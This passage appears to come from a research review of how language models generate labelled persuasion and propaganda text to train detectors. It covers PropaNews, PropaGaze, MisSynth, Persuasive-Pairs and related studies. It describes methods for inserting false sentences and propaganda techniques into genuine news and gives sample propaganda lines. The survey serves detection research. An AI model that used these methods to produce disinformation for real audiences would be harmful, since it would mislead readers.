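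Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small model to generate text using the same data, Anthropic's claims and arguments. They then had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Texts the model wrote after this extra training changed readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts it wrote before. Texts by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had no more effect than a neutral text.

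### Later collections of stance-based text

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment with single messages written this way, reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They had 24 models write three messages for each of ten political stances, or 720 in all, and tested the messages on 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved opinion 5.77 percentage points towards its stance, compared with a group that read nothing. An earlier version, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), includes the three prompts. Each asks for about 200 words in favour of the stance, with slightly different phrasing so that the results wouldn't depend on one choice of words.

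Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether each message was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The strongest models passed every time, but small ones often failed, and models that passed two or fewer of the three checks on average had no persuasive effect. Labelling a text "persuasive" because its prompt asked for persuasion is therefore much safer with a capable model. Persuaficial's four models are capable enough that such failures are a minor worry, but its open-ended prompt doesn't specify a side, so nobody can check whether the model argued for the right one.

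More recent studies often use the stance as the starting point for a chat. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 6,157 participants. Some were in a placebo group, and each of the others chatted with one of four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which argued against that person's view. The model's messages in such a chat depend partly on the person's replies, so these transcripts are less suitable for testing a detector that reads one passage at a time.

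Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, took away the model's choice of technique. They had three models attack 972 press releases from US government agencies and laboratories, using each of the 23 SemEval techniques in turn and writing both a press statement and a social media post each time:

972 press releases × 23 techniques × 3 models × 2 formats = 134,136 texts

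Each text is labeled with the technique the researchers requested, which open-ended generation can't provide. The label may not cover every technique in the text, though, because a model told to use only whataboutism may well add some loaded language.

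## Inserting named propaganda techniques into factual news

Technique insertion starts with factual text, such as a news report or a neutral summary of one, and adds persuasion techniques the researcher has chosen. The researcher often also knows where each technique appears. Kao and colleagues used this method on press releases. Unlike Modzelewski and colleagues with Persuaficial, the researchers in this section trained detectors on the text they generated.

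In studies that tested detectors on both kinds of text, the gains were much larger on generated articles than on human ones. Across all the studies, gains on human writing ranged from barely measurable to large. They depended partly on whether the detector had to judge if an article was false, find where it used a technique, or identify which technique a given sentence used.

### How PropaNews combines a false sentence with a technique

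Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, built PropaNews to train detectors of false news, so its labels mark whether an article contains false information, not whether it is persuasive. They first read about 40 false articles from untrustworthy sites. About a third used propaganda techniques to make the false claims convincing, and more than half mixed one or two false claims with otherwise accurate reporting. Earlier generators produced articles that were mostly false and made no deliberate use of propaganda, so detectors trained on them had few examples that resembled false news written by people.

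PropaNews imitates the human pattern by changing very little of each article. The articles are genuine news from outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. A summarising program scores each sentence by how likely it is to belong in a summary, and the researchers delete the highest-scoring one. BART, an early language model that can fill gaps in a text, writes a false replacement that fits the surrounding sentences. BART then adds a propaganda technique to support the replacement.

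The replacement must be fluent, but it must not simply restate the deleted sentence, because it would then be true. Huang and McKeown trained BART with one loss for each requirement. A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. If y* is the deleted sentence, the loss for fluency is

L_m = −log P(y* | the rest of the article)

This is small when BART gives the original sentence a high probability, so BART learns to write sentences that belong in the gap.

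For the other requirement, the researchers used an inference model, a program that estimates whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They gave each new sentence y' the reward

r(y') = −P_nli(y*, y')

where P_nli(y*, y') is the estimated probability that the deleted sentence entails the new one. The reward is close to 0 for a sentence that doesn't follow from the original and close to −1 for a paraphrase.

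During training, BART writes two candidates for each gap. It produces y' by sampling words with some randomness, and y'' by always choosing the most likely next word. The loss compares their rewards:

L_s = −(r(y') − r(y'')) × log P(y' | the rest of the article)

Suppose the inference model gives y' a 0.1 probability of following from the deleted sentence and y'' a 0.8 probability. The rewards are −0.1 and −0.8, a difference of 0.7, so reducing the loss makes BART more likely to write y'. If the probabilities were swapped, the difference would be −0.7 and training would make BART less likely to write y'.

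The full loss is a weighted sum of the two:

L_final = α × L_m + β × L_s, with α = 1 and β = 0.01

Adding L_s reduced the share of replacements entailed by the original sentence from 7.8% to 3.2%. The researchers then used the same inference model to filter out such replacements.

A sentence that doesn't follow from the original can still be true if it reports some other fact. Huang and McKeown therefore had about 400 crowdworkers search trustworthy news for evidence, and kept only the sentences the workers marked as inaccurate. Workers had to choose "inaccurate" if they found no support, so the label covers claims the workers couldn't confirm as well as claims known to be false.

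### The two techniques in PropaNews

Huang and McKeown chose one technique that relies on emotion, loaded language, and one that doesn't, appeal to authority.

To create an appeal to authority, the researchers compiled a list of prominent experts from the public database Wikidata and added the people named in the article. For each candidate, BART completed a sentence that began with the person's name, the words "confirmed that" and an opening quotation mark. The researchers kept the completion that the model scored as most natural. Because almost the same phrase appeared in every generated appeal, a detector could have learned to look for it. The researchers therefore varied the verb and the word order and sometimes added a setting, such as "in a conference".

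For loaded language, they took 1,017 examples from PTC in which an adjective or adverb conveyed the emotion. They trained a second BART model to choose where to insert such a word and then to generate the word. When the model rewrote the passage in a single step, it altered other words about 25% of the time. With two separate steps, it did so about 2% of the time.

One of their examples begins with a sentence about clashes between protesters and police in Cairo's Tahrir Square. The appeal to authority adds a quotation from "Egypt's President" giving the number of dead and injured, and the loaded-language version changes "clashes" to "deadly clashes". Neither change is a clear case of its technique, because newspapers routinely attribute casualty figures to officials, and "deadly" conveys that somebody died as well as adding emotional force. SemEval annotators leave doubtful passages unmarked,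 so they might not have marked either one.

The finished dataset has 2,256 articles, half genuine and half altered. Of the altered articles, 30% contain an appeal to authority, 30% contain loaded language, and 40% contain only the false sentence. Huang and McKeown released the articles but withheld the generator because of the risk of misuse.

### PropaNews detectors on human-written false news

Huang and McKeown trained two detectors on PropaNews, RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT) and GROVER (an existing model for generating and detecting fake news). They tested both on human-written articles that the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes had examined. The PolitiFact set has 369 false and 517 genuine articles, and the Snopes set has 280 false and 430 genuine articles.

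They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false article a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the average of four training runs, in per cent. "Checked" means that crowdworkers had confirmed the false sentences.

| Training data | PolitiFact, RoBERTa | PolitiFact, GROVER | Snopes, RoBERTa | Snopes, GROVER |
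|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier generated data | 57.65 | 52.77 | 48.42 | 50.47 |
| PropaNews, unchecked | 60.39 | 55.23 | 51.52 | 52.39 |
| PropaNews, checked | 65.34 | 60.43 | 53.03 | 54.09 |
| Checked, without appeal to authority | 63.21 | 58.28 | 50.78 | 53.22 |
| Checked, without loaded language | 64.65 | 56.93 | 51.92 | 51.68 |
| Checked, without either technique | 61.83 | 52.82 | 52.77 | 50.93 |

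PropaNews was the best training data in every comparison, but the detectors were still weak. RoBERTa ranked a false PolitiFact article above a genuine one about 65% of the time. On Snopes it did so only 53% of the time, little better than chance. That was nearly five points higher than with the earlier generated data, which had been no help on Snopes articles.

Huang and McKeown's abstract reports an improvement of 3.62 to 7.69% in F1 score, but their results give the same numbers as differences in AUC (54.09 minus 50.47, and 65.34 minus 57.65). The experiment did not measure the F1 improvement described in the abstract. The two measures are not interchangeable, because F1 depends on the score at which a detector starts flagging articles and AUC doesn't.

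The last rows of the table show that removing both techniques lowered RoBERTa's score on PolitiFact by 3.5 points and GROVER's by 7.6. On Snopes, it lowered RoBERTa's score by only 0.3 points and GROVER's by 3.2. RoBERTa did worse on Snopes with loaded language alone (50.78) than with neither technique (52.77). The PropaNews scores had a standard deviation of 2.8 to 6.2 points across runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Overall, the techniques seem to help, more reliably for GROVER than for RoBERTa.

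Human checking of the training articles mattered about as much as inserting propaganda techniques into them. RoBERTa did better on both test sets when trained on checked articles without the techniques than on unchecked articles with them, while GROVER did better when trained on the unchecked articles.

Huang and McKeown generated more unchecked articles, expanding the data to as much as ten times its original size, and tested RoBERTa on PolitiFact. The detector improved until the data reached about five times its original size, then levelled off. They attribute the remaining gap between their articles and human ones to differences in style, the small number of techniques, and the inserted content being entirely false.

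The PropaNews paper also examines the false articles that RoBERTa missed. Detecting about 30% of them required background knowledge of the kind found in public databases, such as what a law says, and about 48% required knowledge of recent events. The rest required comparing several documents. RoBERTa correctly identified 69.0% of false articles published before 2019 and 51.9% of later ones. More examples of propaganda techniques would not supply the missing knowledge. PropaNews is therefore evidence that inserted techniques can help a program detect false news, but it does not show whether they help a program detect persuasion.

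In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) generated false news by changing only the facts. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B list the facts in a COVID-19 article in a table, alter one of them, and rewrite the article to match. In one article, a map of confirmed cases in Illinois became a map of "confirmed non-cases". They report that BERT got better at detecting fake news when generated articles made up a smaller proportion of its training data. Such articles would be poor positive examples for a persuasion detector, because they can be false without being persuasive. The method was also much easier than the one used for PropaNews, since a few prompts to a general model replaced the specially trained BART models, the inference model and the losses.

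### How PropaGaze turns a summary into propaganda

Liu and colleagues used prompts too, and their generated articles have labels for the techniques themselves. PropaGaze combines 79 human-written articles from PTC with two generated collections: RUWA-Gaze, with 497 articles about the war in Ukraine, and Politifact-Gaze, with 593 articles about politics. Each generated article went through the same steps:

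1. GPT-3.5 summarised a published news article, keeping the main events and objective facts.
2. GPT-3.5 listed the main people and organisations involved, and the researchers selected one at random.
3. They set an intent, which is the goal that the new article should serve from that party's perspective.
4. They drew propaganda techniques at random, three for each article.
5. GPT-4 wrote the article by working these techniques into the summary.
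6. The model described the feelings that the article might arouse in readers, and people skimmed the result for obvious errors.

The summary has the same purpose as the neutral sentence in Persuaficial but preserves more of the facts, so the model has to invent fewer. The intent also determines which side the article takes, which Persuaficial's open-ended prompt does not specify.

The library closure from the earlier sections can illustrate the process. Suppose the summary reports the plan to close on Sundays and the £9,000 saving, the chosen party is the council, and the intent is to make the closure look responsible. The three techniques are appeal to authority, false choice and name-calling. A model might write:

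"The council's finance director, an accountant for thirty years, calls the saving essential. Either the library closes on Sundays or the town goes broke. Only a handful of noisy bookworms object."

Each sentence contains one of the requested techniques, and PropaGaze would label all three. But "the town goes broke" is also an exaggeration and perhaps an appeal to fear, which would go unlabeled because nobody requested it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They consider the labels precise because a requested technique is usually present, but they did not check the articles for other techniques. A detector trained on these silver labels may learn to ignore real persuasion that the generator added without being asked.

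Techniques chosen at random may also not suit the subject as well as those a propagandist would pick. For example, an article about a parking dispute may be assigned flag-waving. Liu and colleagues note that somebody still needs to check whether the techniques fit their articles.

The generated articles are also shorter than the human-written PTC articles and contain fewer techniques, averaging 266 to 339 words and about 3.5 techniques, compared with 885 words and 12.8 techniques. The density of techniques is similar, but the human articles contain far more neutral text that a detector could mislabel.

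### Large gains on generated articles

Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of detector to mark the words that use a propaganda technique and to name the technique. One was a small neural network that other researchers had designed for PTC, and the other was Llama-7B-Chat, a small general model from Meta. They compared both with GPT-4-Turbo, which they prompted with either one example or none.

They scored the marked words by intersection over union, which is the amount of text marked by both the detector and the label, divided by the amount marked by either. If each marks ten words and five of those are the same, the score is 5/15, or about 0.33. They scored the technique names by the F1 score averaged over techniques.

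In the table, "few" means about 55 generated articles, the same number as in the human training set. "Many" means roughly 300 articles about the war or 350 about politics. Each detector was trained and tested on articles from the same collection.

| Detector | War: word overlap | War: technique F1 | Politics: word overlap | Politics: technique F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no example | 0.073 | 0.097 | 0.152 | 0.226 |
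| GPT-4-Turbo, one example | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.183 | 0.269 |
| Small network, few articles | 0.089 | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| Llama, few articles | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.253 | 0.281 |
| Small network, many articles | 0.545 | 0.591 | 0.449 | 0.461 |
| Llama, many articles | 0.506 | 0.607 | 0.409 | 0.453 |

With a few hundred articles, the small network's technique F1 on the war articles rose from 0.139 to 0.591. The test articles came from the same prompts and models as the training articles, so a detector can do well on them by learning how GPT-4 typically writes a requested technique. It may also benefit from copying the gaps in the training labels, because the test labels have the same gaps.

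The study's best-known result does not include human writing. The abstract reports that the trained Llama identified techniques with 203.4% more word overlap than GPT-4-Turbo given one example. That figure averages a 283% gain on the war articles and a 123% gain on the political ones.

### Smaller gains on human articles

To test whether the generated articles help detectors with human writing, Liu and colleagues trained each detector on some of the human-written articles from PTC, then on generated ones, and evaluated it on the remaining human-written articles. The table gives the technique F1 scores.

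| Generated articles added after human ones | Small network | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.191 |
| Few about the war | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Many about the war | 0.272 | 0.258 |
| Few about politics | 0.210 | 0.204 |
| Many about politics | 0.298 | 0.273 |

Every addition raised the score, and the larger collections raised it by about 0.07 to 0.09. Adding the full set of war articles also raised word overlap, from 0.140 to 0.224 for the small network and from 0.179 to 0.243 for Llama. Llama's 0.243 is 47% better than GPT-4-Turbo's result with one example, compared with the 203.4% reported in the abstract.

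So some of what the detectors learned from the generated articles carried over to human writing, even from a different subject area. But the detectors still performed poorly. The best score, 0.298, was about half of what the small network reached on generated war articles.

The exact size of the gains is also uncertain. Only 30% of the 79 human articles, about 24, were in the test set. At 12.8 techniques per article, they contain roughly 300 labelled passages, divided unevenly among 16 techniques. A few correct answers on the rarer techniques can noticeably change the average, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error.

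The experiment also doesn't show whether generated articles can replace human ones, because the detectors were always trained on human articles first. The researchers didn't compare the generated articles with an equal number of additional human ones. PTC has several hundred articles, so this comparison would have been possible for the technique labels.

GPT-4-Turbo and the small network were also fairly weak detectors to compare against. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 beat an older network of the same type on PTC, but that a RoBERTa-based detector trained on the human labels did better than all the language models tested, including a version of GPT-3.5 with additional training. Generated articles may add less to a detector that has already been trained on all of PTC.

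### Generating examples of rare techniques

A more efficient use of generated text is to fill particular gaps in a human-written corpus. PTC has many examples of loaded language and name-calling but very few of whataboutism or the straw man, in which a writer attacks a distorted version of an opponent's argument. A detector trained on PTC can get a reasonable overall score without recognising the rare techniques.

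In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators*, Alhindi, Muresan and Nakov (2023) tackled this problem for fallacies, errors of reasoning that overlap heavily with persuasion techniques. They combined five human-labelled datasets: PTC, a game about arguments, material from educational websites, and two collections on COVID-19 and climate change. The number of examples per fallacy ranged from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000.

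They gave GPT-3.5 the name of a fallacy and between zero and five human-written examples, and asked for new examples in the same form, such as a sentence or a tweet. In PropaNews and PropaGaze, by contrast, the model alters an existing article. They generated as many new examples as there were human-written ones, up to 100 per fallacy from each dataset, but none for very common techniques such as loaded language. They then trained T5, an open model from Google with three billion parameters, on both sets of examples together.

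Some of the output is crude. Given a sentence in which a television host cites a social scientist on Google's influence over elections, GPT-3.5 produced "As a dog groomer, I can tell you that the earth is flat," an obvious appeal to an irrelevant authority that few propagandists would write.

The generated examples still helped on human-written test sentences. For PTC, the table shows the F1 score for each technique when the prompts contained a single human example, which was the best setting.

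| Technique | Human examples only | Human and generated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whataboutism | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Red herring | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| False choice | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Comparison to Hitler | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Irrelevant authority | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
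| Slogans | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Doubt | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Fear or prejudice | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Flag-waving | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Loaded language | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Name-calling | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Straw man | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average over techniques rose from 0.36 to 0.52, with more than a third of the gain coming from whataboutism and red herrings. Accuracy, which gives more weight to common techniques, rose less, from 68% to 74%. The detector also improved slightly on loaded language and name-calling, although the researchers had generated no examples of either. It may have chosen these labels less often when a rarer one was correct.

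The average also rose in the other four datasets. The biggest improvement was on the educational examples, from 0.45 to 0.76, and the smallest was on the argument game, from 0.54 to 0.61. On the COVID-19 data, the average reached only 0.25, and the scores for red herrings and irrelevant authorities stayed at zero.

Some of the scores for rare techniques rest on very few test sentences. Alhindi and colleagues partly attribute the zero for the straw man to how few examples the test set contains. Small samples can hide a gain or inflate it, so the jump to 0.63 for whataboutism shows that the detector learned to recognise some cases, but not how reliably it would do so in new articles.

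GPT-3.5 generated more useful training sentences from prompts with one example than from prompts with five. Alhindi and colleagues had expected five to work best because the model could pick up what the examples had in common, but it tended to imitate one of them, and its output was repetitive. The sentences generated from one example were less similar to the human-written ones. This suggests that variety matters more than close imitation, at least when the human examples are already in the training set.

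The detector's task was easier than in PropaGaze in one respect, because every test sentence contained a fallacy and the detector only had to name it. It did not have to recognize neutral sentences, and Liu and colleagues found that language models wrongly flag many of these. The improvement therefore applies to sorting persuasive passages by technique and may not apply to finding them in a newspaper. Alhindi and colleagues also tested only on data from the same five collections, and did not compare the generated examples with the simpler option of repeating the rare human-written ones during training.

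### A control with meaningless text

A detector may improve after training on generated examples only because it has learned the format of the answers or which labels exist. *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) included a control for this.

The researchers used MISSCI, a dataset of false health claims that cite real scientific papers. Human annotators had identified the faulty step that leads from each paper to the claim and assigned it to one of nine fallacies, including false choice and hasty generalisation. For each claim in the development set, a program retrieved the five most relevant passages from the cited paper, and a language model used them to write new faulty steps, each labelled with its fallacy. Because the passages came from the real paper, the generated fallacies distorted actual findings and were less likely to be contrived.

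Poliakov and Shvai first trained Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on 299 generated examples. Its F1 on the human-labelled test set, averaged over fallacies, rose from 0.550 to 0.622. When they replaced the generated text with meaningless filler and kept the labels, F1 was 0.512, lower than before training. The gain therefore came from the content of the examples rather than their format.

Adding examples raised the score up to 2,344 examples, where it reached 0.690, but with 2,984 it fell to 0.647. PropaNews showed a similar limit, though its score levelled off instead of falling.

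Five small models all improved after training on text generated by GPT-5. Scores rose from 0.334 to 0.711 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.553 to 0.718 for Mistral Small 3.2, the best of the five before training. The published score for GPT-4 without training was 0.649.

The gains were uneven across fallacies, so the average can rise even when the score on a particular technique falls. An older Llama model's score rose from 0.110 to 0.954 on the fallacy of exclusion (leaving out relevant evidence) but fell from 0.614 to 0.479 on false equivalence.

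These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Poliakov and Shvai chose the number of examples and the generator by comparing scores on the test set, so they tuned the method to the same data they used to judge it. They also showed the generator 96 human-labelled examples and used them to monitor training, but they did not report how well a model trained directly on those examples would do. As in Alhindi and colleagues' study, every test item contained a fallacy.

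### A test on Slavic news and debates

The competition on Slavic languages was a harder test because it added two techniques, appeal to pity and false equivalence, that have no labelled examples in the SemEval 2023 corpus. The competition's texts are parliamentary debates and social media posts, and some passages contain no persuasion technique.

Wang, Nurbakova and Calabretto (2025), in *Team INSAntive at SlavicNLP-2025 Shared Task*, supplied the missing techniques by having GPT-4o write 50 news articles in each target language. They gave it a topic and the definition of one technique, and asked for 800 to 1,000 words with at least one paragraph that used the technique. They also told it to put a marker before and after each such paragraph and to use "reasonable arguments and logic" elsewhere. The training data therefore has machine-written paragraphs both with and without the technique,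 so machine authorship alone doesn't reveal the label. However, the labels depend on the model's own markers, and the unmarked paragraphs may contain other techniques.

The team got most of its additional training data by having GPT-4o translate SemEval articles into the Slavic languages. The Russian training set, for example, grew from 27 articles to 844. The team trained several versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and also gave some of them explanations written by a language model.

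The team came first of seven in deciding whether Russian passages contained persuasion, with an F1 of 0.87, but last in Bulgarian, with 0.81. Naming the techniques was much harder, and the team's best F1 averaged over techniques ranged from 0.14 in Slovenian to 0.26 in Polish. The larger models rarely predicted appeal to pity or false equivalence, even though the team had generated articles specifically for these two techniques.

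One likely reason is that each article needed only one marked paragraph, so the generated articles may have provided as few as 50 positive examples per language among thousands of translated passages. The team also discarded passages longer than 1,000 characters, which may have removed some of the generated ones. Wang and colleagues did not train a version without the generated articles, so we can't tell whether these articles helped a little or not at all.

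*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) presents a human-labelled corpus and initial detectors, and lists synthetic data as a future way to improve them. It names two groups of techniques that need particular attention: simplification and distraction, the latter of which includes whataboutism, red herrings and the straw man. In Alhindi and colleagues' tests on PTC, generated examples produced the largest gains on whataboutism and red herrings and none on the straw man, although straw man detection did improve on their climate and COVID-19 data.

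## Checking that generated texts match their labels

A label should describe the text the model produced, which may differ from what the prompt asked for. As described earlier, a model told to soften a text may remove the persuasion altogether or change the facts. A model asked for a plain paraphrase might also overdo it, turning "a heartless plan" into "a monstrous attack on our children", which is persuasive but much stronger than its source.

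A model may also refuse to write the requested text. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked for messages that gave the recipient a dishonest reason, such as pretending to want time together outdoors. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35% of these requests. If nobody removes such refusals, they end up in the dataset labelled as persuasive texts.

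People can catch these errors by reading the output, as crowdworkers did for the false sentences in PropaNews. Persuaficial has 65,280 texts, so its makers checked only samples.

### The two checks on Persuaficial

Modzelewski and colleagues first checked the neutral sentences used for open-ended generation. One of the researchers trained two annotators on 50 English sentences. The annotators then independently compared 200 other sentences with their source texts. Both accepted 91.2% of these sentences as factual.

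The rules were strict about small changes. For example, if the source says that one named man fainted after a vaccination, "People fainted" is an error. The researchers describe most of the mismatches as minor, such as "Introduce the law!" becoming "The law will be introduced," which turns a demand into a prediction.

The second check covered 400 of the finished English texts. Two annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each one:

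- Facts: does the text keep the factual meaning of the source passage or, for open-ended generation, of the neutral sentence?
- Persuasion: does it use at least one of the six groups of techniques?
- Instruction: does it do what the prompt asked?

For 88.2% of the texts, both annotators answered yes to all three. On the persuasion criteria alone, presumably the last two questions, the figure was 97.69%. About four in five of the failures therefore concerned only the facts, and most of these were small deviations. (Neither percentage of 97.69 nor 91.2 corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 400 or 200, so the researchers may have left a few out.)

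Modzelewski and colleagues give no separate result for subtle rewriting, the method most likely to remove the persuasion altogether, but we can make a rough estimate from the overall failure rate of 2.31%, or about nine texts in 400. If the sample had 100 texts from each method and all nine failures were subtle rewrites, 9% of the subtle texts would be mislabelled. A perfect detector would then have a recall of about 91% on them, because the nine texts it correctly left unflagged would count as misses. If the failures were spread evenly across the methods, its recall would be about 98%.

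This estimate depends on the annotators' standard, which was lenient. The justification group covers any statement with a supporting explanation. Read literally, that includes "The pool is closed because the heating has failed." The annotators also knew what each text was supposed to be, since they compared it with its prompt, and every text in the sample came from a request for persuasion. We therefore can't tell how often they would have called a neutral text persuasive. The study could have measured this by including some non-persuasive paragraphs and hiding the prompts.

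The check also covered only English. The labels on the 41,280 texts in the other five languages rest on the assumption that the models follow instructions as well in Polish, for example, as they do in English.

### How Persuasive-Pairs measures a change in persuasion

Yes-or-no questions can't show how much more or less persuasive a rewrite is than its source. Pauli and colleagues measured this in Persuasive-Pairs, a set of 2,697 rated pairs they presented in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Each pair consists of a short English text and a rewrite by GPT-4, LLaMA3 or Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers asked the models to make the text more persuasive in half the cases and less persuasive in the other half.

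The source texts are 75 to 300 characters long and come from PTC, ChangeMyView, clickbait headlines on Twitter, US presidential debates, and conversations in which one person urges another to give to charity. All already had some sign of persuasion, so the models had something to weaken. The models were prompted to keep to a similar length, because readers may find a longer text more persuasive for that reason alone.

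Three annotators compared each pair of texts. Each annotator chose the text with more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, which gives a six-point scale. They could not call the texts equal, so "marginal" also covered pairs they could barely tell apart.

The researchers' alpha of 0.61 is high for judgements about persuasion, but they had screened the annotators. They discarded a batch and had it rated again if its annotator failed the attention checks or agreed too little with the others, which affected 15.9% of the annotations. Only 18 people contributed to the final dataset, and one of them completed 24 batches of 90 pairs, or roughly 80% of the set. The alpha therefore measures agreement among a few careful readers and probably overstates how well the general public would agree.

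To get one number for each pair, Pauli and colleagues average the three ratings. If X is the original text and X' the rewrite, the score is

PS(X|X') = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

Each rating s is 1, 2 or 3 if the original uses marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive language, and −1, −2 or −3 if the rewrite does. A positive rating means rewriting made the language less persuasive. Swapping the two texts reverses the sign.

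Suppose the original is "It is a heartless plan" and the rewrite is "Some residents have concerns about the plan". Two annotators find the original moderately more persuasive and one finds it heavily more persuasive. The score is (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33. The table compares this with two other invented pairs.

| Pair | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weakening | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |
| Hardly any difference | 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 |
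| Strong disagreement | 3, 1, −3 | 0.33 |

The last two pairs get the same score for opposite reasons, so anyone who filters a dataset by score should also look at the individual ratings.

### Predicting the ratings

Collecting three ratings for every new text would be slow, so Pauli and colleagues trained a model to predict the score. They started from DeBERTaV3-Large, a language model from 2021, and trained it on every pair of texts in both orders so that it would learn to reverse the score's sign when the texts were swapped.

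They tested the trained scorer by cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine, predicting the tenth, and repeating this until every part had been the test set. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, where 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Using only the difference in length between the two texts gave 0.388, so the scorer evidently relies on much more than length. Length carries some information because the models tended to shorten texts when weakening them and lengthen them when strengthening them, despite the instruction.

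It also worked well on text sources it wasn't trained on, and on Mixtral's rewrites when it was trained without any of them. But it underestimates large differences. For LLaMA3's plain paraphrases, it predicted an average of 0.77, while the human average was 1.13.

Researchers could not use this scorer as is to check the subtle rewrites in Persuaficial. It was built for texts of up to 300 characters and processes at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per pair. An average English source text in Persuaficial and its subtle rewrite total about 225 words, which would probably exceed the token limit. The scorer was also trained only on English.

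This method suits short texts that have a neutral version for comparison. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) applies it to explanations written by a language model, scoring each against a neutral explanation of the same case. A different program estimates the probability that the explanation contains any persuasive language. Using both measures would also help check subtle rewrites, since a good one should score as less persuasive than its source but still count as persuasive.

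### What the scores showed about instructions

Pauli and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the annotators' choices matched the instructions. Like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the instruction was to make a text less persuasive, agreement was substantial or almost perfect for every model and every text source. When it was to make a text more persuasive, agreement was lower for every model and for every source except the conversations about charity.

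The source texts were already persuasive, which may be why making them more persuasive was harder than making them less persuasive. For example, a model can remove a clickbait headline's exclamation and its promise of a shocking secret, but it is hard to make the headline more shocking. If so, Persuaficial has the same problem, because all its source texts are persuasive too.

The words that best distinguished the two kinds of rewrite are consistent with this change in tone. "Truly", "every", "must" and "shocking" were typical of the more persuasive versions, and "might", "seems", "some" and "potentially" of the less persuasive ones.

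Pauli and colleagues then used the scorer to compare five models on about 200 new texts. All five could make texts more or less persuasive when asked, though the smallest, Mistral 7B, was significantly worse than the others at making them more persuasive. LLaMA3 was the best at making them less persuasive. Without the length limit, GPT-4's "more persuasive" texts scored considerably higher, so a dataset's length limit affects how persuasive its texts are.

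All five models made texts less persuasive when asked only to paraphrase them. But this effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that gives a model its role. The researchers gave LLaMA3 different roles and asked it to paraphrase the same texts, without mentioning persuasion. As a tabloid journalist, it typically made the texts more persuasive, and the difference in persuasiveness between these paraphrases and those it wrote as a journalist for a scientific magazine was significant. It also used more persuasive language as its role moved from centre-right to right-wing to extreme right-wing politician. Of these three roles, only the centre-right politician made the texts less persuasive on average.

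Readers can't tell how persuasive a text is from the word "paraphrase" in a dataset's description. If two research teams gave the same model the same request but used different system prompts, one team's paraphrases could be much more persuasive than the other's.

### Scores from different tests disagree

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) reused the scorer as one of nine automated tests of persuasion. For that test, they had fifteen models rewrite 230 texts from Persuasive-Pairs to be more persuasive. In the other tests, the same models did tasks such as arguing for a false claim, persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, and playing a con artist asking for money.

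The tests ranked the models very differently. Excluding one test with unreliable results, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25. Seven models came first in at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. Part of the disagreement arose because refusals scored zero and some models refused only certain tasks. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with each other.

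Researchers can't rely on a general ranking of persuasiveness to choose a model for generating training data, because a model that wins debates may be mediocre at rewriting headlines and may refuse to write propaganda. The scorer may also be less accurate for today's models than it was in 2024, because models that write better can make a text more persuasive in ways that were absent from the scorer's training data.

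### Using language models as judges

A general language model can compare two texts without being trained on thousands of human ratings. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way to study whether the recipient's gender affects persuasive messages. GPT-4o compared pairs of texts on 19 categories, including appeals to emotion, appeals to authority and politeness, giving each category a score from −3 to 3.

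Language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers ran every comparison twice with the order reversed. If εₐ is the score of the first text against the second in the original order, and ε_b is the score after the swap, the final score is

ε = (εₐ − ε_b) / 2

A judge that gives a score of 2, then −2 after the two texts are swapped, is consistent, and the final score is (2 − (−2))/2 = 2. A judge that always favors the first text by 1 ends up with (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so its bias cancels out. GPT-4o's scores were consistent after the swap in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the set of texts.

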